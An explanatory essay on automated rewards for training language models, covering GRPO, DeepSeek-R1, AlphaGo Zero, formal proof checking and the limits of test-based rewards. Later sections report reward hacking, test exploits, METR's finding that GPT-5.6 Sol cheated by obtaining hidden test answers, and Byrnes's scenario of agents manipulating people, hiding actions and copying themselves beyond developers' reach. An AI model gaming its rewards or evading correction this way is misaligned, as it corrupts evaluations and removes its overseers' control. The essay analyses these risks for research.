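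Their argument gives a reason to look for better feedback than people can provide, but it doesn't show that a model's own judgments are better. If the model judges a false statement to be true, it will reward itself for a flawed proof of it. Superhuman performance also doesn't always need superhuman feedback, since a person can check a mate in three that she could never have found.

Wang and colleagues propose a method for training a reward model on its own scores. The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt. The reward model scores them and discards those with scores close to the average it predicts for that prompt. It then trains to score the remaining good answers higher and the bad ones lower. This raised the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%. A policy trained with the improved reward model won 33.9% of comparisons on one benchmark, up from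 30.2% with the original.

The benchmarks had their own labels, so the reward model's gain in accuracy was real, though small. The model had no new facts to learn from, but it could apply what it had already learned more consistently and to the kinds of answers the policy was now writing. The same step could also strengthen a bias. If the reward model scores long answers slightly too high, they will end up in the "good" group more often, and the next update will train it to score them even higher.

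### How well model judges do on hard tasks

In a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, strong model judges agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people usually agree with each other. But that figure covers general conversation and measures approval rather than correctness. The judges also favoured longer answers and answers they had written themselves, and the order of the answers affected their choice. Current judges are much stronger, but Elasky and colleagues still found that weaker models accepted too many wrong answers to hard problems when nobody challenged them.

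Those problems had answers that a program could check. For open-ended work, developers need experts to provide a standard, but Leike points out that eventually no one will be expert enough to do this. He suggests testing judges on deliberately damaged work, as in the CriticGPT study. Someone who adds a flaw to a research plan knows that the new version is probably worse, even if nobody can say how good the original was.

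Inserted flaws are hard to make realistic. CriticGPT did better on inserted bugs than on natural ones, and it learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the bugs contractors had inserted. A judge could pass a test built on inserted flaws by spotting the mistakes people think of adding, while missing those that models make.

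## Rewards computed without a rater

An automated reward can correctly score an output that nobody understands. Of the two proofs that raters found equally convincing, one was sound and the other had a gap in a step that none of them could check. If someone writes both in a formal language, a proof checker can test whether each line follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. It accepts the sound proof and rejects the other, even if no mathematician could follow the step or would have chosen the method.

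In the earlier example, a learner with only the raters' verdicts was wrong about the 30% of convincing proofs that were flawed. A perfect checker reduces this error to zero, and one that catches half of the flawed proofs and never rejects a sound one reduces it to 15%.

Rodriguez Dominguez, who argued that human supervision leaves a permanent error floor, makes an exception for signals of this kind. Leaving out signals that come from models, his formula for the available information is

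I(Y*; S_H, S_A) = I(Y*; S_H) + I(Y*; S_A | S_H)

Here Y* is the truth, S_H is the signal from people, and S_A is a signal from another source, such as running a program. The last term is the information S_A adds to what S_H already provides. For the convincing proofs, the raters' verdicts provide no information, and a perfect checker provides 0.88 bits per proof, which is all the information needed to determine whether each one is sound. He concludes that the floor disappears when the extra signal determines the truth. Even then, the model still has to find proofs that the checker accepts.

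### One training step

Suppose a model in training gets the question "How many three-digit numbers are divisible by 7?" and writes eight answers. Two give 128, which is correct. Five give 142, which wrongly includes the 14 multiples of 7 with fewer than three digits. One gives 129. A program compares each final number with the answer key and gives a reward of 1 to the two correct answers and 0 to the rest.

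Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its reasoning models, turns these rewards into advantages, which set how strongly training reinforces or discourages each answer:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the two correct answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. A limit on the size of each update keeps one lucky answer from changing the model too much.

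The size of the push depends on how rare success is.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When the model solves a problem once in eight tries, training strongly reinforces that answer. The model learns nothing from a problem when its eight answers are all right or all wrong, because they all get the same reward.

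Most of the eight answers were wrong in the same way, so a majority vote would have chosen 142. Scoring each answer against the answer key identifies the minority as correct, which more votes from the same model could not have done.

The program checks only the final answer, not the reasoning. One of the correct answers might list the multiples and the other might use a method that no textbook contains, but both receive +1.73. A correct answer would receive the same advantage even if it contained two mistakes that cancelled out. Every token in an answer also receives the same advantage, including those in a useless detour on the way to 128. Over many questions this partly corrects itself, much as random errors by raters do, because useless detours also appear in wrong answers.

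Some methods use the answer key to judge individual steps, without a person having to read them. Yang and colleagues describe one called Math-Shepherd, which stops a solution partway, has a model finish it several times, and counts how many completions reach the correct answer. If 6 of 8 completions succeed when they start just before a step, but only 1 of 8 succeeds when they start just after it, that step was probably a mistake.

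### Go without human games

Go offers the clearest comparison between learning from people and learning from results, because the rules alone determine who has won. According to Quanta Magazine (2017), the early versions of AlphaGo first imitated 100,000 games by top amateurs, then played against themselves and learned from the results. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

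AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game became famous. The part of AlphaGo that had learned from human games put the chance that a person would play it at about 1 in 10,000, so a program that only imitated people would almost never have chosen it. AlphaGo chose it because it also searched ahead and estimated each position's chance of winning, which it had learned to do from the results of games against itself. It won the game. One of the live commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but Fan Hui, the European champion AlphaGo had beaten in 2015, soon came to admire it. So at least one strong player recognised a good move that he would have been unlikely to play.

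AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, started with only the rules and no human games. At first it placed stones at random. Its neural network learned to predict the moves that its own search would choose and the eventual winner. Because the search looked ahead, it usually picked better moves than the network's first guess. As the network learned to guess those moves directly, each new search started from better guesses. The rules of Go determine the winner of each game, so the training did not rely only on the program's own judgments. DeepMind (2017) wrote that the technique was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

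*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports that after three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a later and stronger program. Both of the defeated programs had started from human games.

The 100–0 score does not isolate the effect of human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. For a fairer test, the researchers trained a network of the same design to imitate expert players. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but within a day the self-taught program was playing better. A network that predicts people accurately has to predict their mistakes too, so the imitating network had learned the professionals' weaknesses along with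 their strengths.

Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes a commentary by the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who concluded that reinforcement learning can do much better than systems that rely on human expertise. That is clearly true for Go, but the human expertise in this comparison consisted of demonstrations. Nobody trained a version of AlphaGo on professionals' ratings of its moves, so the experiment can't show how well such a version would have played.

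### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

A language model can't start from nothing as AlphaGo Zero did. A network that wrote random characters would almost never solve an equation and receive a reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero therefore started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, which DeepSeek had pretrained on web pages and e-books. The "Zero" means that its developers skipped the usual training on demonstrations before reinforcement learning.

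*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes a simple reward. A program checked whether the final answer was correct, or whether the code passed a set of tests, and added a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions per training step, and training ran for 10,400 steps, which makes about 5.3 million answers. At five minutes per answer, one person would need more than 200 years of full-time work to read them all.

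The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each problem, the score reached 86.7%. Both 77.9% and 86.7% are far above the average for human contestants, though the best contestants also score far above it.

The answers also became much longer. The model began to check its work, go back and try other approaches, and at one point in training it suddenly began using the word "wait" far more often. Nobody had written examples of this behavior or rewarded the model for it. Training reinforced these longer answers because they were more often correct.

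*Nature* published the paper in September 2025. A longer version, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), acknowledges that the pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematical reasoning and code, and that some of the web pages in it contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The model may therefore have learned the behaviour from this text rather than invented it. One of the main disputes about automated rewards is how far reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what it has learned from such text.

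### Limits set by human examples

Guo and colleagues skip the demonstrations because, they argue, a model that learns to reproduce human reasoning has its performance "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars" and can't explore better ways of reasoning that people don't use. This is the demonstration limit, applied to the reasoning steps as well as the final answer. Their argument is about people who write solutions, not people who compare them.

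They present it as a hypothesis, and their results only partly test it. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through, and the model was weaker at ordinary tasks such as writing. To build the more usable DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added several thousand examples before reinforcement learning, mostly taken from R1-Zero's correct answers. People rewrote some of them in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. R1 then went through reinforcement learning, a second round of training on examples, and a final stage of reinforcement learning.

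| Test | R1-Zero | R1 before the final stage | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Chinese high-school olympiad 2024 | 88.1% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1,444 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 24.7% | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| Arena-Hard (preferred answers) | 53.6% | 75.6% | 92.3% |

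R1-Zero did better than R1 on the Chinese olympiad and on science questions, which fits the idea that human-style examples limit a model. But R1 did slightly better on AIME and much better at programming. The two models also differed in the amount and kind of training, and R1's examples were mostly R1-Zero's reasoning, reworded. A direct test would be to give one copy of the base model human-written solutions, give another none, and then train both the same way.

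There is better evidence of a small tradeoff between readability and performance. To stop R1 from mixing languages, the researchers added a reward for the share of words in the right language. The reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but they kept it because people prefer answers they can read.

### Preference rewards, late and briefly

R1 also had to be helpful and harmless, and no program can check a poem or a piece of advice against an answer key. Guo and colleagues used reward models for these tasks, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking, in which the policy finds ways to score well without doing the task well. R1-Zero had trained against its rule-based reward for 26 times as many steps. For reasoning tasks, the researchers avoided learned reward models because they had seen models exploit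 them in large-scale training.

This is the overoptimisation described earlier, and DeepSeek dealt with it by stopping early. The KL penalty gave little protection, since its weight for R1-Zero was only 0.001. The researchers also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the policy every 400 steps, so the model could keep moving away from its starting point as long as that raised the reward. This is safe only if the reward stays accurate on outputs unlike any seen before. The rule that compares the model's answer with the correct answer, 128, meets that condition because it is as accurate at step 10,000 as at step 1.

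The preferences used to train the reward model for helpfulness came from DeepSeek-V3, so they were not directly human either. The model compared each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order, and the researchers kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. They also balanced the lengths of the winning and losing answers so that the reward model would not learn to prefer longer ones.

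The final stage raised R1's scores mainly on the two tests that measure which answers are preferred. Those gains are weaker evidence of better answers than they seem, because DeepSeek-V3 had compared the training pairs using the prompt format from Arena-Hard, one of the two tests. The reward and that test therefore relied on much the same standard. This overlap is a less likely explanation for the improvement in programming, which probably came more from the automated rewards that continued throughout the stage.

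Guo and colleagues expect machines trained this way to surpass people at any task that a verifier can check effectively, however complex it is for humans. They are much less confident about tasks such as writing, where a reliable reward is hard to build. Their forecast also depends on the model sometimes succeeding, because it learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong.

### Proofs that a program can check

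DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training questions because it is hard to check automatically whether an ordinary written proof is correct. Formal languages such as Lean avoid this problem. A mathematician or a model writes the theorem and proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in July 2024, combined a language model with the kind of search and self-training used for Go, and learned from proofs that Lean had accepted. It solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, which only five of the more than 600 contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, equal to a silver medal and one point short of gold. But people translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took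 up to three days, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

Later systems used the same signal in different ways. According to Yang and colleagues, Kimina Prover learns from whether Lean accepts a proof, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2 first breaks difficult theorems into smaller goals. DeepSeekMath-V2 went back to proofs in ordinary language and used a trained model to judge whether they are correct, complete and rigorous. This covers mathematics that nobody has translated into Lean, but it again relies on a judge that can be wrong.

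Suppose a model writes hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, more than mathematicians have time to read, and only some come with Lean proofs. Anyone can check those proofs by running the code. The other results remain unverified until mathematicians work through them or someone formalises them.

For the results with Lean proofs, nobody has to understand the argument to know that it works. The kernel checks only the proof, so a person still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the theorem in the manuscript. A valid proof also doesn't show how the model was trained, because Lean could check proofs from a model that had learned entirely from raters.

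### What people still supply

An answer key is a form of human supervision, because somebody had to work out the answers or find them in a book. The 26,000 mathematics problems that DeepSeek used came from exams and competitions, so people had already solved them. Its automated checks for programming problems also relied on human work. For several thousand contest problems, a language model wrote candidate tests, and the researchers used existing solutions to filter them. They removed tests that correct programs failed and kept those that exposed incorrect programs.

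Unlike a rater, someone who writes an answer key works out the answer once, and a program can then use it to score millions of attempts. She can spend a week on the problem, use a computer or ask a colleague. The program compares only the result, so a model that reaches the right answer by a method she would have dismissed as nonsense still gets the reward. But an answer key only covers problems that someone can already answer, or for which someone can construct the answer in advance, as when a person multiplies two primes and asks the model to factor the product.

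Yang and colleagues rank sources of reward on a five-level scale, from L0 to L4, by how much input people must keep supplying during training.

| Source of reward | What people still supply | Level |
|---|---|---|
| A rater's comparison | A judgement for each training example | L0 |
| An answer key or tests written for one task | A new answer or set of tests for each task | L0 |
| A reward model, rubric or model judge | Judgements or criteria that apply to many outputs | L1 |
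| The model's confidence, or agreement among its answers | Mostly the tasks | L2 |
| A game result or a proof checker | The rules or the checker, and mostly the tasks | L2 |
| Results on tasks that the model generates | Broad goals, constraints and starting conditions | L3 |
| A system whose tasks and rewards develop along with the model | Intentions, safety constraints and independent oversight | L4 |

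RLHF covers the first two levels, because raters' comparisons are at L0 and the reward model trained on them is at L1. The answer keys used for R1-Zero are at L0, below the reward model, because every new problem needs a new key. Yang and colleagues intend the scale only to show which parts of training still need people, and they say it does not measure capability or reliability. The lower level of answer keys therefore does not mean that a model trained with them is less able to surpass people.

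L2 includes both the strongest and some of the weakest rewards, which is why the two should be kept apart. If the earlier example had no answer key and training rewarded the most common answer, the five answers of 142 would each have an advantage of +0.77, and the correct answers would each have −1.29. Training would make the mistake more common, so it would win the next vote by a larger margin. Yang and colleagues report that training on majority votes can help at first and then collapse as the model learns to exploit its own votes. Majority voting requires less from people than an answer key does, but it adds no information from outside the model.

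An automated reward can even bring back the demonstration limit. SWE-RL, a method for training models to repair software, scores each repair by its similarity to a stored correct one, so a better repair that looks different gets a lower score. Kimi-Dev, another coding system, runs the repaired program in one stage of its training and rewards the repair if the program works, so an unfamiliar repair can earn the full reward.

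To judge whether humans limit the model, it is more useful to ask what they need to know. A rater has to know which of two outputs is better. Whoever writes an answer key has to know the answers, and whoever writes a test suite has to know how a working program behaves. With a proof checker, someone has to state the theorem correctly but doesn't need to know whether it is true. In Go, people only need to know the rules.

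At L3, people don't have to choose each problem. In Absolute Zero, a model sets its own programming tasks and a Python program checks the solutions. The model earns one reward for setting tasks that are useful to learn from and another for solving them. Similarly, in STP, one part of the system proposes theorems and another tries to prove them. People still decide what kind of task the system learns from, and they supply the programming language or proof checker that determines whether it has succeeded.

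## What limits automated rewards

An automated reward uses a test instead of a rater's judgement, but training reinforces any answer that passes, including answers that the test's author never meant to accept. A model that never produces a passing answer can't learn from even a perfect test, and many tasks have no test.

### Passing without solving the problem

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a hard programming problem. Ten solve it, 20 pass by exploiting a weakness in the tests, and 970 fail. All 30 passing attempts get the same reward, so two thirds of the attempts that training reinforces are exploits.

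If training makes every passing attempt more likely by the same factor, the model ends up passing almost every time but solving the problem only a third of the time. That is still much better than 1%, but the pass rate greatly overstates the improvement. The model could also end up using only exploits, because a single exploit may work on many problems while each problem needs its own solution.

Exploits matter most on problems the model can barely solve. If 500 attempts had solved the problem and the same 20 had exploited the tests, only 4% of the passing attempts would be exploits. The hardest problems are also where automated rewards would be most useful for taking a model beyond its human teachers.

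Better tests help a great deal. If they caught 19 of the 20 exploits, exploits would fall to 9% of the 11 passing attempts. Overly strict tests make the problem worse. If they let every exploit through but wrongly rejected half of the real solutions, 80% of the passing attempts would be exploits.

### How often tests are wrong

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of one of the most widely used coding benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. In each one, the model gets a description of a bug or missing feature and changes the code. Hidden tests then check whether the change works. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI included it.

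The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the description. The share is probably lower in the full set, because the audit covered problems that models often failed, but the faulty problems it found already make up about 16% of that set.

Most of the faults caused the tests to reject correct work. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention. One set of tests required a function name that the description never gave, so a working solution with a different name would fail.

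In training, a test like that would reward similarity to one programmer's solution, which would bring back the demonstration limit. It would also reward memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes.

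OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. An automated review found faults in 27.4% of the tasks, and a separate review by engineers found them in 34.1%. Some tests checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers considered this the most common fault in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% in the automated review.

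Tests that check too little do more harm in training than tests that are too strict. If a test rejects every attempt, the model learns nothing from that problem, but if it accepts an incomplete fix, training makes similar fixes more common. Likewise, it was usually more dangerous for raters to overrate bad work than to underrate good work.

Both benchmarks are for evaluating models, so the audits don't show how often the tests used in training are wrong. Training sets can be much larger, which makes it hard to have several experts review every problem. But OpenAI says that capable models now make such faults easier to find, because they can inspect the tests and run the code.

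### A model that cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR considers a model to be cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In some cases, the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer.

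| How METR counts attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. An automated reward that checked only whether the model passed would count all of the cheating as success. To correct the reward, someone has to look at how the model passed and decide which methods were legitimate. That person needs to recognise cheating but doesn't need to be able to do the task, so human judgement can become the limit again when the cheating is hard to spot.

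METR tested the finished model and did not study how its training led to the cheating. METR also notes that the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

### Abilities the model already had

Even with perfect tests, reinforcement learning may only make a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem in one attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

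Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time but never solves B. Its average pass@1 has risen from 16% to 45%, but its pass@256 has fallen from almost 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. In one experiment, they trained Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

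| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After the first 150 steps, pass@1 rose by another 16 percentage points on the training problems but by only 3 on the test problems, and pass@256 fell on both.

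With enough attempts, a model can guess the right number after faulty reasoning, so the researchers read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. In one set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 25 only rarely, but at least one of its solutions used correct reasoning for 24 of them. The pattern was similar for programming problems, where guessing is nearly impossible because a program must pass every test.

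Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what current methods of training with automated rewards can achieve. They say the contrast with Go arises because a language model can produce vastly more outputs than a Go program can, and most of what it could write is nonsense. The model needs pretraining to find any correct answers, but pretraining also keeps its attempts close to what it already tends to write.

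Their claim that base models always overtake the trained ones is too strong for their own data. On a different mathematics test, the model after 150 training steps solved 97.2% of problems within 256 attempts, compared with 96.2% for the base model. Their argument that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base model relies partly on a close analysis of only two problems.

The limit they describe comes from pretraining, not from raters. A base model has learned from the writing of many experts, so it may succeed once in 256 attempts at tasks that the people training it can't do. RLHF has the same limit, because it also reweights outputs that the starting model could already produce. A correct answer is much more useful when a model gives it reliably than when it gives it once in 256 attempts, especially if nobody can tell which attempt is correct.

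Training on a stronger model's solutions had a different effect. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's long solutions solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts both were given. So small models can learn to solve more problems, but here the new ability came from demonstrations.

### Larger models and longer training

Later studies disagree about how general the result is. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) tested models trained on several kinds of task. On AIME, the mathematics contest, a base model with 7 billion parameters eventually caught up with its trained version, but one with 32 billion never did. On logic puzzles, which are probably rarer in pretraining text, both trained models could solve problems that their base models could not. However, pass@k depends on the settings used to sample answers, according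 to the paper. Yue and colleagues had found that the same 32-billion-parameter base model, Qwen2.5-32B, did catch up on AIME with a version trained with different reinforcement learning, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

The amount of training also matters. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that short training mostly taught a model to put its answers in the expected format. Another 2,000 steps raised accuracy under lenient marking from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the researchers consider a modest but real gain in reasoning.

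The paper also looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved every problem at least once in 64 attempts, and succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts. This supports Yue and colleagues, but the problems were easy, and a model learns most easily from problems it already sometimes solves.

The finding about format also makes the early gains in pass@1 harder to interpret. Yue and colleagues gave their base models no worked examples in the prompt, and these models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical answers. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to present answers rather than to find them.

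### When every attempt fails

A pass-or-fail reward gives the model nothing to learn from if every attempt fails. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and makes eight attempts per training step, it has less than a 1% chance per step of getting any reward from that problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that problems just beyond a model's ability, where it most needs new methods, provide no signal. The paper argues that a curriculum, which controls the order and difficulty of the problems, can help a model overcome this lack of signal.

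A program that checks only the final answer gives a zero to both a failed proof with a promising idea and a page of nonsense. A mathematician can prefer the failed proof because a person can reward partial progress, as the Enduro raters did when they preferred clips in which the car was getting closer to passing another.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) showed in *RL Grokking Recipe* that an automated reward can sometimes give partial credit too. They based their problems on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. They invented a programming language for the game, so no model could have seen the language before. In one group of problems, the model had to write a program that accepted every tape containing a given sequence of colours.

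Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model, solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. Training it with a pass-or-fail reward did not improve it. Rewarding it for the share of tests that each program passed helped at first, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, and the model still produced almost no complete solutions.

Training on partial credit can stall in this way because a program can pass many tests without being close to a solution. For example, a program that accepts every tape passes every test where the right answer is to accept. A policy trained only on partial credit may converge on programs like this.

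The researchers then used partial credit as a warm-up before switching to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 steps, the model still solved less than 1% of the problems. Then its success rate rose suddenly, and it eventually solved all the test problems.

This is strong evidence against a fixed limit at pass@128. The original model failed about 12,800 times in a row, while the trained model could solve the whole group of problems. The original model might have succeeded once in a million attempts, but so rare an ability would have made no practical difference. The result depended on people designing a reward with useful intermediate steps, and it covers a narrow, artificial kind of problem. Sun and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mainly sharpened existing skills when the problems were easier or the training setup was weaker.

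### Tasks with no quick test

Many valuable tasks have no program that can check them. Yang and colleagues give creative writing and open-ended questions as examples, where several answers can be good and their quality depends on the context. A program can count the words in a condolence letter, but it can't tell whether the letter would comfort the recipient.

Other tasks have a reliable test that takes too long. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million answers. If each answer required a one-week laboratory experiment, a laboratory running 1,000 experiments at a time would need about a century to test that many. A model could learn from fewer attempts, but automated rewards that work well for arithmetic may still be almost useless for designing treatments whose effects take years to appear.

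Training on checkable tasks could still help if the skills carry over, as they do within mathematics. After Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems, its pass@1 on a separate set of mathematics problems rose from 34.5% to 76.3%, though part of this gain may have come from better formatting.

Sun and colleagues used programs that simulate a bouncing ball to test how far such skills carry over. Models trained on rotating containers and rotating objects separately could often solve problems that combined the two. They did much worse when a problem needed a different kind of solution, such as recognising starting conditions that make the ball repeat the same path forever. These were all programming tasks with exact answers, so skills would have to carry over much further to help a model give advice or write an essay.

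The evidence from 2026 gives little reason to assume that this happens automatically. In August, Yang and colleagues still described open-ended tasks and agentic tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions, as difficult to reach with verifiable rewards. Most of the approaches they discuss create new rewards for these tasks, using rubrics, model judges or the results of actions, instead of relying on skills learned from mathematics. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that short training mainly teaches a model how to format its answers. If so, that part of the gain would not help the model write a condolence letter.

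A more direct test would give extra reinforcement learning on mathematics and code to only one of two copies of a model. Experts could then compare the copies' legal advice or research plans without knowing which copy produced which. Their judgments would still measure approval, so the test would ideally also track what happened when people used the advice.

### Which consequences to reward

Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from the consequences of their actions, but a developer still has to choose which consequences to reward. In their fitness example, the agent would learn to improve measurements such as heart rate and steps, while the system would adjust how it combines those measurements into a reward so that the user becomes more satisfied.

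In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) objects that a powerful agent could satisfy such a reward in ways nobody wants. If the reward counts steps on a fitness tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a machine that shakes it. If it counts Spanish exam results, the agent could bribe the examiner. Byrnes, who studies how to give reinforcement learning agents safe goals, agrees that this kind of learning could produce superhuman abilities, but disputes that it would produce an agent people can reliably steer.

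Silver has suggested that human feedback could catch such problems. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, he describes a system that detects when its actions distress people and changes its goal in response. He says he doesn't claim to have the answers and that the idea needs a great deal of research.

Byrnes replies that an agent rewarded for human feedback could get more of it by pressuring or manipulating people. He thinks the second level of training doesn't solve this if every available combination of measurements would lead a powerful agent to behave dangerously. For example, a system that can adjust the weights on 100 measurements, including steps, sleep and profit, can find the combination that users like best, but that combination may still be unsafe.

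Byrnes's argument depends on the agent being very capable. A present-day fitness assistant can't threaten its user into exercising, and if it finds a smaller exploit, the developer can change the reward and retrain it. Byrnes accepts that this cycle of testing and correction works for now, but he expects it to fail once an agent can predict the corrections and plan around them, for example by hiding what it is doing.

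A better reward might not be enough either. An agent chooses between plans using its own learned estimate of future reward, which may be wrong about a plan it has never tried. Training can correct the estimate after the agent carries out the plan, but that is too late if the agent has already copied itself somewhere its developers can't reach.

One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that developers may have to solve reward exploitation before they can build extremely capable systems. If so, making systems more capable would also produce tools for making agents safer. Byrnes replied that he expected AI companies to fix the dishonesty of language models like o3 very soon, since they could train against lying and cheating as easily as they trained for correct answers. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, more than a year later, suggest that this has been harder than he expected.

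Developers could reward only short-term results, which would give an agent less reason to make dangerous long-term plans but would also sacrifice much of what Silver and Sutton hope to gain from learning by experience. Byrnes points out that other DeepMind researchers developed a method called MONA to prevent agents from learning effective strategies that people don't understand. Silver and Sutton consider such strategies the main reason to move beyond human judgement, but the MONA researchers consider them a danger. A developer who used MONA would be keeping something like the judgement limit for the sake of safety.
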